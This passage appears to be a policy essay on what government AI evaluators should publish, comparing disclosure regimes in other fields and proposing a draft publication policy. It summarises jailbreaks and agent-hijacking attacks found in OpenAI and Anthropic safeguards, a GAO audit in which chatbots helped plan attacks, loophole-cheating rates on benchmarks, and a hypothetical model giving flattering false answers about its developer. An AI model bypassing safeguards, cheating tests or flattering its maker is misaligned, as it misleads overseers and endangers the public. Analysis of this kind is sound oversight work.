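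A company's response counted as adequate only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document the response publicly and state which finding had prompted it.

| What Larch's developer does next | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| Announces that, because of the evaluator's report, Larch now rejects claims to work for the newspaper | Yes, if the change is proportionate |
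| Makes the same change and tells only the evaluator | No |
| Announces the change without mentioning the evaluator | No |
| Thanks the evaluator and promises to "keep improving safety" | No |
| Does nothing | No |

The 86% therefore includes an unknown number of faults that developers fixed quietly. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Developers can have good reasons to keep quiet, since a description of a repair can help attackers find what it doesn't cover. A company may also have known about a fault before the outside report and see no reason to credit the report. The 25 documented responses may not all be successful repairs, because an announced mitigation may not work. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently.

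The count also doesn't measure how much difference publication makes. That would require comparing published findings with similar ones that evaluators reported only in private. And the headline figure combines very different kinds of evaluator. AISI can call a developer's engineers, while a university group may just post a paper and hope that someone at the company reads it.

Governments did not respond much more often. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

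### Repairs after a private warning

We know of several cases where an evaluator's finding clearly led to a repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

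Between May and August 2025, AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining the filters that look for dangerous content. OpenAI says that AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives similar examples. Government testers could get harmful material past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this flaw. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations by encoding them. Anthropic redesigned that part of its safeguards because a patch would have stopped only one version of the attack.

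Both evaluators endorsed these accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers to "concrete security improvements", and the AI Security Institute recommended the companies' posts to its readers. But the details come from the companies, which chose the examples and had an interest in looking cooperative.

In these cases, the evaluators told the developers about the faults privately, and the public learned of them in September 2025, after the repairs. These cases are good evidence that testing leads to repairs, but not that publication does. If anything, they show that an evaluator can achieve a lot without publishing. The companies had given the testers unreleased safeguards, models with the protections removed and frequent meetings with engineers. A developer that expected every weakness to be made public might have offered less.

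Another weakness of private repair is that outsiders can't tell whether it worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI may well have been right, but customers had only the company's statement to rely on.

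More recently, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released its report on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators needed less than 12 hours with each platform to get information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO named the four platforms but did not identify them in the detailed findings, and it withheld the prompts.

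All four companies replied in writing. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceXAI described safeguards they had added since the tests, while Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers, though nobody independent checked that result.

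The audit at least put four companies' explanations on the record. It's much harder to say whether it made anyone safer, because developers replace their models every few months and would probably have changed their safeguards between spring and November anyway. The clearest effect may be political. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, promised an early hearing on AI risks.

### Buyers and investors

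The argument for expecting more from publication is that companies care about their reputations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Investors could use ratings to judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build products on a model could learn what problems they might inherit.

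Stelling and colleagues rated developers' written safety policies, not their models. Twelve companies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved considerably by adopting practices already in use. But Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, even though several groups publish ratings of this kind.

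There is little sign that customers have acted on government test results. Raconteur advised banks, hospitals and law firms to consider AISI's findings when choosing a supplier, and predicted that bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority would update their guidance, but it didn't name an organisation that had changed its mind about a purchase. No published study seems to have measured whether test results affect purchases.

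A procurement rule that barred a department from buying any model that failed a particular test could have much more force than advice. Press accounts of AISI's and CAISI's reports don't mention such a rule, though some departments may have one. Governments have rejected models for other reasons. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices by February 2025, more than seven months before CAISI published its first evaluation of the company's models.

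No study appears to have measured how share prices respond to government AI reports. Such a study would compare a company's share price after a report with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when AISI and its American counterpart reported on their models in 2024. Google's parent company is publicly traded, but any one model is a small part of its business. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, might be a better candidate, but a single report on a single company would be very weak evidence.

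Investors could use more information. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Investors could learn from government test results about hazards that a company's own statements leave out. However, companies may say so little because few investors ask.

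### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, so *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compares restaurants that had to display a grade with others that did not yet have to.

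They found that inspection scores rose and that diners paid attention to the grades. Revenue increased by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was probably the most popular example of disclosure improving a product.

The result about illness has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) went back to the hospital data and added cases that doctors had reported to health authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore unusually high at the time and would have fallen without them. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

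Part of the rise in scores also seems to have come from some inspectors grading more generously. Scores bunched just above 90, where a single point separated an A from a B. In an earlier article, Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, which makes the grade useless for choosing where to eat. The criticism leaves intact the finding that diners responded to the cards, but it greatly weakens the case that the cards made diners healthier.

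### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In an apparent success, New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992 (Hannan and colleagues, 1994).

But surgeons can also lower their death rates by avoiding patients who are likely to die. Adjusting for patients' risk is supposed to prevent this, but surgeons see things about a patient that don't appear in the statistics. When Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

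Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) avoided the problem in *Is More Information Better?* by following all elderly patients who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, since surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with states that had no report cards.

Bypass surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients by comparison. Patients' hospital costs in the year before the operation, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by around 4% to 5%. Heart-attack patients had slightly more bypass operations overall, but the extra operations went to healthier people. Sicker patients ended up in worse health, and total costs rose. The report cards also made sicker patients more likely to go to hospitals that were good at treating them, but this benefit didn't make up for the harm.

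The study covers only elderly patients and the first few years, so the report cards may have worked better later. Still, it shows that a published score can improve while what it is supposed to measure gets worse.

### Stress tests for banks

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much money a bank would lose in a severe recession. American regulators published results for the 19 largest banks in May 2009, in the middle of a financial crisis, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) found that investors had already worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not how short. Share prices fell further for banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors expected. Investors therefore learned something new from seeing a comparable number for each named bank.

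The American test also came with a way to fix capital shortfalls. Banks had a deadline for raising the money, and the Treasury had promised to supply it if they couldn't. The European test of July 2010 was much less useful. Only seven of 91 banks failed, and Ireland's largest banks passed a few months before the country needed an international rescue. An AI evaluation could give similar false reassurance.

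Accurate disclosure can do harm too. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Goldstein and Leitner built a mathematical model in which banks benefit when investors don't know which ones are weak. Suppose ten banks each have to sell an asset for at least $100 million or collapse. Six of the assets are worth $130 million and four are worth $70 million. Buyers can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, $106 million, and every bank survives. If the regulator reveals what each asset is worth, the four weak banks collapse.

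Now suppose a recession reduces the values to $120 million and $50 million. The average is only $92 million, so with no disclosure all ten banks collapse. With full disclosure, the six strong banks survive. The regulator can save eight by giving the same "pass" to the six strong banks and two of the weak ones, because the average value in that group is $102.5 million. The best policy therefore depends on conditions, and sometimes it is to publish a deliberately vague result.

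This argument gives AI developers little support. It works for banks because a loss of confidence can destroy one that would otherwise have recovered. Losing customers wouldn't weaken Larch's safeguard, and hiding the fault doesn't protect the newspaper.

### Do AI evaluations meet the same conditions?

Publication seems to work best when readers can compare products fairly and act on what they learn, and when a firm can't easily improve its result without improving the product. AI evaluations do not yet fully meet any of these conditions.

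Comparisons between AI models are improving. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests did not support comparisons between platforms, partly because it had run so few trials and had given two platforms one scenario and two others a different one. AISI and CAISI do compare models on the same tests, but they don't share a standard, and small differences in set-up can change a score. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

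In December 2026, a private company, Gray Swan, tried to fill the gap by launching a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats on a task by exploiting a loophole. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures how often an attacker's hidden instructions take over the model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3%, and an Nvidia model did worst at 94.3%. Buyers can use numbers like these, but a single letter grade for each company would be misleading, because one Google model did very well on one test and another did very badly on the other.

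A more serious problem is that customers have much less reason to act on dangers to other people than on dangers to themselves. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C for hygiene may get ill himself. But a business that buys a model with weak safeguards against biological misuse suffers no more than anyone else if a stranger uses that model to make a weapon. It may even prefer the model because it refuses fewer requests. Customers do have a strong reason to care about hidden instructions, which could expose their own data.

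Publicity about dangerous abilities could even help sales. A finding that a model is the best in the world at breaking into computer networks is alarming, but customers can also take it as evidence that the model is very good at computing. Sam Altman said in April 2026, in remarks that Transformer reprinted, that it is "clearly incredible marketing" for a company to announce it has built a bomb. He was talking about a competitor, Anthropic, so he wasn't a neutral critic, but his point is fair.

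Legislators and regulators can act on behalf of the people who might get hurt, and the AI Security Institute describes its mission as informing governments. The Belfer Center's single case of binding action suggests that legislators and regulators rarely act. Outsiders may also find it hard to know when action is needed, because they "lack reliable ways to judge" whether developers' safety claims are accurate (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

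AI results are also fairly easy to game. A developer can train on the test questions, or it can do something similar to what the surgeons did. Suppose it trains Larch to refuse any request that mentions a word puzzle. Larch's safeguard score would be excellent, but teachers and puzzle fans could no longer use it, and some might switch to a model with no safeguards. An evaluator can catch this by also testing harmless requests and publishing how often the model refuses them.

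Developers can't train models on test questions they never see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google in which the evaluator could test a model without showing the company the prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers expect this method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments. Hiding the prompts from the company wouldn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested.

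### When would a developer volunteer?

An evaluator without legal powers also has to consider how publication affects who takes part. A developer gets something out of being tested, including free expert help with finding faults. As eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, an evaluator that gets a model only after launch misses the period when the developer can still change its safeguards before launch. But the developer also runs the risk of a damaging report. It should volunteer only if

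*B* > *q* × *C*

where *B* is the benefit of taking part, after the cost of hosting the evaluator, *q* is the chance of an adverse published finding, and *C* is what such a finding would cost the company.

Suppose testing is worth £2 million to Larch's developer and an adverse published finding would cost it £5 million. The developer will volunteer for testing if it thinks the chance of such a finding is below 40%. At 30%, the expected cost is £1.5 million, which is less than testing is worth, but at 50% it is £2.5 million, which is more.

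The developers who stay away are therefore the ones the public most needs to hear about. Suppose five developers have the same benefit and cost, but their chances of an adverse finding are 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and each knows its own chance. The table shows what happens under different rules. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Developers tested | Adverse findings expected | Findings published |
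|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, publish every finding | The three safest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Voluntary, publish half of the findings, chosen at random | All five | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Voluntary, publish every finding after a repair, which cuts the cost to £2 million | All five | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Compulsory, publish every finding | All five | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Compulsory, but poor cooperation means the evaluator finds only 60% of the faults | All five | 1.1 | 1.1 |

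If a voluntary evaluator publishes every finding at full cost to the developer, the two riskiest developers refuse to take part, and the evaluator publishes less overall than if it published only half its findings. This is the best argument for withholding some findings. But the evaluator does even better by publishing every finding and lowering the cost of each. Customers have less reason to leave if the report says that the developer has already repaired the fault. If that lowers the cost to £2 million a finding, even the riskiest developer expects to lose only £1.4 million, so it takes part.

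This works only if the developer makes the repair, so the evaluator should keep the full £5 million penalty for faults that remain at the deadline. The developer then saves £3 million by repairing a fault in time. A developer that can't repair its faults will expect the higher cost and may still refuse.

### How compulsory access changes the answer

For the developer with a 70% chance of an adverse finding, full publication has an expected cost of £3.5 million and a benefit of £2 million, so it expects to lose £1.5 million by taking part. A law that fined it more than that for refusing would change its decision. The European Union's maximum fine for refusing the Commission access to a model is at least €15 million, which is easily enough here. The evaluator can then publish everything without worrying about whether the developer will take part again.

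Bad publicity for refusing could have the same effect as a fine. If the evaluator lists the developers that refused, and customers assume the worst about them, refusing may also cost them more than £1.5 million. Economists have long argued that this assumption should make nearly every seller disclose its quality voluntarily, because only the worst would gain from silence. But customers often don't notice what is missing. Mathios (2000) studied American salad dressings before and after the government made nutrition labels compulsory. Makers of low-fat dressings had already put the fat content on the label, while most makers of high-fat dressings had left it off. Once the law required it on every label, the fattiest dressings lost market share, so leaving it off had been helping their sales.

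A company that resents compulsory access might provide only what the law requires. In the table, poor cooperation reduces the expected number of findings from 1.8 to 1.1. That is still nearly twice as many as when developers volunteer and the evaluator publishes everything at full cost, but far fewer than when developers volunteer and the evaluator waits for repairs. The case for compulsion is strongest when the riskiest developers would otherwise refuse to take part.

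The details of the law matter too. According to MINT Research, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. If a developer can choose its own auditor, it has an incentive to pick a lenient one, and the summary could then be about as uninformative as a San Diego restaurant's A grade.

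## Who should decide, and what should a written policy say?

Whoever decides what a government publishes about an AI model has something to gain or lose from the choice. The table lists six candidates.

| Who decides | What they know best | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's scientists | How much the test really proves | Towards publishing, because papers build reputations |
| The evaluator's director | The institute's other work and its promises to developers | Towards keeping developers and ministers friendly |
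| A minister | The government's other aims | Against bad news about a policy, or about a company the government is courting |
| A security agency | What attackers can already do | Towards secrecy, and towards keeping useful flaws for itself |
| The developer | The model and its safeguards | Against adverse findings |
| An independent panel | Depends on its members | Towards the views of whoever appoints or pays it |

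Scientists don't always favour openness. AISI's roughly 100 staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so they bring different habits of secrecy. Someone who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to treat it gently. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators declare such conflicts and wait before joining a company they have assessed. They concede that banning everyone with industry connections would be impractical, because so few people have the skills.

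Ministers answer to voters, which is the best reason to let them decide but also tempts them to misuse that power. In October 2019, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent Boris Johnson a finished report on Russian interference in Britain. He cleared it only after the general election in December, and it came out the following July. The government said the checks had taken a normal amount of time, which would have been harder to argue if he had been given a deadline.

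Britain already lets officials publish figures that ministers may dislike. Under the code of practice for official statistics, a department's chief statistician decides what to release and when. AISI's director could have the same authority. But unlike unemployment figures, AI evaluation results could help someone break into a computer, so a security agency would need a way to object.

### How other investigators publish

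Air accident investigators publish their conclusions and protect much of the evidence behind them. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators send a draft report to the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft. Each country normally has 60 days to comment, and investigators must either amend the report or, if the country wants, attach its comments. Investigators should publish the report within a year if possible, and otherwise issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

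Annex 13 also protects witness statements and cockpit recordings. Investigators publish only the parts that matter to their analysis. Anyone who wants the rest has to persuade an authority that releasing it would do more good than harm, including harm to future investigations. American law goes further and bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in claims for damages. The board lets manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, but it writes the analysis itself. The transport department must answer each recommendation the board makes to it within 90 days.

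Like air accident investigators, an AI evaluator could promise a developer's engineers that their interviews would stay confidential while it published its conclusions. But unlike an airliner crash, an AI test can happen without the public knowing, so the evaluator has to announce that it took place. Otherwise nobody outside would know to ask for the report, and someone could quietly cancel it.

Bank supervisors keep much more secret. American examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, and the bank may not reveal its own rating. The public normally learns about formal enforcement orders but not about the warnings that come before them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors learned this in April, when the Federal Reserve published its review.

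Bank supervisors keep their findings secret partly because they fear bank runs, and partly because they can order a bank to change without publicity. At the largest American banks, they also keep examiners on site permanently. An AI evaluator without these powers has to rely more on publicity.

American nuclear inspectors combine the two approaches. Charnock and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant. The commission publishes its ordinary inspection reports, but when a report concerns a plant's defences against attack, it publishes only a covering letter that says whether the inspectors found a problem and roughly how serious it was.

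Drug regulators publish their reasoning. The European Medicines Agency releases an assessment of each new medicine after approval or refusal, with commercially confidential material removed. If a company withdraws its application, the agency publishes its assessment so far. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must publish its reviews of drugs with new active ingredients, including disagreements among its reviewers, within 30 days of approval.

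Until 2025, the FDA generally did not publish its letters refusing to approve drugs, and left companies to describe them. In 2015, Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases included only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. A government AI evaluator that lets developers summarise its findings can expect similar omissions.

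The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Casper and his co-authors conclude that developers would respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. For Larch, the imaginary crossword model, this might mean that the evaluator has a right to test the model, the developer must answer each finding and repair the safeguard, and the evaluator then tests the repair and checks again a few months later. Publication would help most with the response step, because readers could see whether the developer had answered.

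### Flaws that a government wants to use

Sometimes part of the government wants to keep a software flaw secret so that it can exploit the flaw. The United States and Britain each have a process for deciding whether to tell the software's maker.

The American process follows a charter that the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw submits it to a board of about ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the board's secretariat. The other members have five working days to object to the submitting agency's recommendation on whether to disclose the flaw. If they can't agree, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, it aims to tell the maker within seven working days; otherwise it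 reviews the flaw every year.

Congress requires an annual report with some unclassified numbers. The 2023 report says the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret after an earlier review. It doesn't say how many flaws the government was still keeping secret.

Under Britain's process, which the intelligence agency GCHQ described publicly in 2018, the default is to disclose a flaw. A panel of experts from the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, considers each flaw and passes disagreements to a more senior board. In exceptional cases, a decision can go to the Foreign Secretary. At least once a year, officials review each decision to keep a flaw secret, and an independent commissioner oversees the system. GCHQ does not appear to publish a regular count.

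People who know a lot about spying dominate both processes, and the companies and hospitals at risk are not represented in either. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before hackers stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but in May criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

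An AI finding may not fit either process. Both cover weaknesses in particular products, which would include an unknown flaw that a model discovers in a router but not the model's general skill at finding flaws. Both also exempt information that a partner shared with conditions. An agency might argue that this exemption covers everything an evaluator learned from a model it borrowed under a confidentiality agreement.

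### What would the current proposals make public?

Most proposals would make developers publish more. Few say anything about what a government evaluator should publish.

| Proposal or law | What someone would have to publish | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Developers: safety plans, a report on each new model, a summary of the yearly audit and a redacted audit report | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
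| Bill to write CAISI into law, US House | No duty to publish test results in press accounts | Passed by one committee, with no House vote reported |
| American AI Security Act, US House | No duty in press accounts | Referred to committees in November |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, US House | No duty in press accounts | Announced in August |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers: safety plans and a report on each new model. The state: a yearly anonymous summary of incidents | In force, with the first state summary due in 2027 |
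| Illinois's audit law | Developers: summaries of yearly audits | Passed, with audits from 2028 |
| Utah proposal | Developers: safety protocols | Withdrawn, though its sponsor plans to bring it back |
| AI Safety and Security Bill, UK | Not specified, though the public should know who sets the limits and on what evidence | A committee's recommendation |
| Statutory AI oversight body, UK | Developers: unspecified transparency requirements | A committee's recommendation |

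The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the American bills, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Audit reports would go to the public, the Commerce Department, and federal and state attorneys general, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two main sponsors. The government would keep a public register of developers. According to PolicyRisk, the audit summary and redacted report would be due within 30 days. Developers could remove trade secrets, cybersecurity details and some other information from their reports on new models.

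Its future is uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, but had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both chambers.

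Obernolte's bill concerns the evaluator itself, CAISI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the bill had cleared its committee, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills in the same package had reached a House vote by mid-September. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years. That would be ten times the centre's reported funding. A larger budget would pay for more tests, but it would not give the public a right to the results.

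The American AI Security Act could make testing compulsory without telling the public the results. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing it. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. This would give the government power like a bank supervisor's, but the agency holding the findings might want to use them itself. The milder Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let CAISI ask developers how much of their research is done by AI systems, though MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* notes that taking part would be voluntary.

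Britain is debating whether to give AISI a basis in law. The government promised to do so before the institute was renamed, according to Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but the bill has not appeared. In September 2026, Parliament's human rights committee called for a single statutory body to oversee AI, with power to set transparency requirements and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

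In November, a Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. According to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Separating these roles would help with publication, because AISI could report a bad result without having to defend a decision to allow the model. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute also wants AISI to be independent of ministers and to stay out of regulation.

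Some members of the House of Lords have tried to act faster by amending a bill already before Parliament. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to a cybersecurity bill, all concerning statutory powers for AISI. The government has been less definite. After the AI minister gave a speech in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his pledges contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

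### A draft policy

An evaluator can write a publication policy without waiting for a new law. The draft below, which no government has adopted, combines practices from the air, drug and nuclear regulators, the processes for handling software flaws, Charnock and colleagues' proposals, ISED's advice to evaluators and Project Zero's deadlines. The exact numbers of days are suggestions.

> 1. The institute will publish a record of every test, listing the developer's name, the exact version of the model, the dates, the subjects tested, the access the institute had and its main conclusion in words. It will publish the record by the day the model is released, or within 45 days of the test if the model is already in use, including inside the company. If the developer cancels the model, the institute will include the record in its next six-monthly digest without names.

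Most of the contents come from ISED's list of basic facts, and the idea for the entry on cancelled models comes from the European rule on withdrawn medicines. The most serious objection is that developers will stop volunteering for tests. However, the record is a small burden on them, since it is published only once the model is in use or without names. The government could also name developers that refuse, as a parliamentary committee quoted by Wired-Gov proposed in 2024, which would draw attention to them. This reply is weaker for AISI than for CAISI, because AISI depends on foreign companies whose own government may encourage them to refuse.

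The record would also be useful after a failure. In Homeland Security Newswire, Londoño argues that a public second opinion helps a business work out whether the problem came from the model or from how the business installed it.

> 2. When the institute leaves out a detail, it will state what kind of detail it left out and why: danger, a developer's confidential information, privacy, the need to reuse test questions, or a legal duty. If the reason is danger, the institute will record in an internal note who could use the detail and what they could do with it.

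The internal note applies the marginal-harm test. Attackers might still learn which model to try from the reason given in the report. The institute can reduce this problem by using the same general wording for every model, as the nuclear commission does in its letters. If even that wording would be dangerous, the institute could leave it out of the report, include the case in a yearly total and explain the case to the committee described below.

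> 3. Every decision to withhold a detail will expire after 45 days if it concerns a fault the developer can repair, and after a year otherwise. The institute can renew the decision if someone who did not make it reviews the detail and agrees that the reason for withholding still applies. If the institute misses a review, the detail stays withheld, but the institute must report the missed review to the committee.

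Agencies should review the details they withhold every year, because some become safe to publish. The American government's ten reversals in 2023 suggest that agencies will release some secrets when a rule makes them look again. Other details, such as instructions for making a virus, will never be safe to publish. Reviewing such a case should take an hour, though a careless reviewer might release the details.

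> 4. Within 30 days of finishing a report, the institute will send the full version to a committee of the legislature whose members and staff can read secret material. The committee can say publicly, without giving details, that it disagrees with a decision to withhold.

The proposed committee is modelled on Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. Its members might leak information, but a greater worry is that they would be powerless. They would know that an AI model was dangerous and be unable to tell voters, and ministers could cite the committee as proof of oversight. The right to disagree in public is meant to prevent this. British law already provides a limited version of that right by requiring the Intelligence and Security Committee to state in its published reports whether the Prime Minister has had anything removed.

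> 5. The developer will see the draft at least ten working days before publication. It can correct errors, ask the institute to remove trade secrets and security details, and add a reply of up to 1,000 words. The developer cannot block the report but can delay it once, by five working days, if it identifies a serious factual error.

This combines Charnock and colleagues' limits on redaction with the aviation rule on attaching comments. Developers have a good case for being heard, but not for a veto. They can fairly argue that they know their models better than a visiting evaluator does, and that a mistaken report could lose them customers before anyone corrects it. The investigators at OpenAI improved their work after the company gave them fuller records. If the developer and evaluator still disagree after 15 working days, readers can see both accounts.

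> 6. The institute will log every change requested by anyone outside the institute, including ministers and other agencies. It will record who asked, what kind of passage it was, the reason, what the institute did and whether the change affects a conclusion. The institute will publish the log with the report, but leave out the removed words.

California's law has a similar rule for developers. A company that redacts its published safety plan must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The obvious way to avoid a log is to make requests by phone. Staff could write those down, but the log would still omit any softening that evaluators do on their own initiative, as METR and Redwood's admission about their OpenAI report suggests.

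> 7. The director decides what to publish. The developer, another agency, the committee or a scientist who worked on the test can appeal to a panel of three people. The panel's members must have security clearance and must not work for the government or a developer. The panel will rule within 14 days, and the undisputed parts of the report will come out on time. A minister can overrule the panel only in writing, and must send the reasons to the committee the same day.

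The United States has a panel that hears appeals about classified documents, although its members come from government departments. It has released more information from about seven in ten of the documents it has ruled on. People probably appeal the weakest refusals, so this doesn't mean that most secrets are unjustified.

Security officials would object that three outsiders might release something whose danger they don't understand. This is why the minister makes the final decision, but must sign for it. The panel could also come to favour the industry it deals with. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that bodies for settling disputes about AI evaluation barely exist yet, so companies or people with an ideology could capture the field. Single fixed terms and public declarations of interest would help.

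AISI could adopt most of the draft on its own authority. The parts that bind ministers would last only as long as ministers wanted them to, unless Parliament put them into law. CAISI would also need the White House to agree, and both evaluators would have to revise their access agreements to match the draft.

### An embarrassing fault

Suppose the institute tests Larch and finds that, when users ask who invented the crossword, it names its developer's chief executive. The error endangers nobody, but the technology minister is due to open the developer's new office the week of the launch, and his staff ask the institute to wait until the following month to publish the finding.

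The record comes out on release day and includes the sentence, "Larch gives false and flattering answers about its developer." The developer asks the institute to remove this as commercially sensitive. The institute refuses, because the sentence contains no trade secret or security detail, and prints the developer's reply that it has corrected the answer.

The evaluator records the minister's request in its log: "The minister's office asked us to publish a month later. We declined." The minister could appeal to the panel and then overrule it, but he would have to give the committee a written reason, and a ribbon-cutting is not a good reason to delay publication. His staff would know this, so they probably wouldn't make the request.

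### A dangerous model that never goes on sale

Another imaginary model, Rowan, helps beginners with a difficult laboratory step that matters for making a dangerous virus. The institute measured this with a harmless substitute. The developer cancels Rowan after seeing the result.

The next digest says, "We tested one model that its developer did not release. It gave beginners substantial help with practical work in biology." The institute withholds the name of the step, the scores for it and the marking scheme because publishing them would be dangerous. It sends the full report to the committee and privately advises other developers to test their own models for the same ability.

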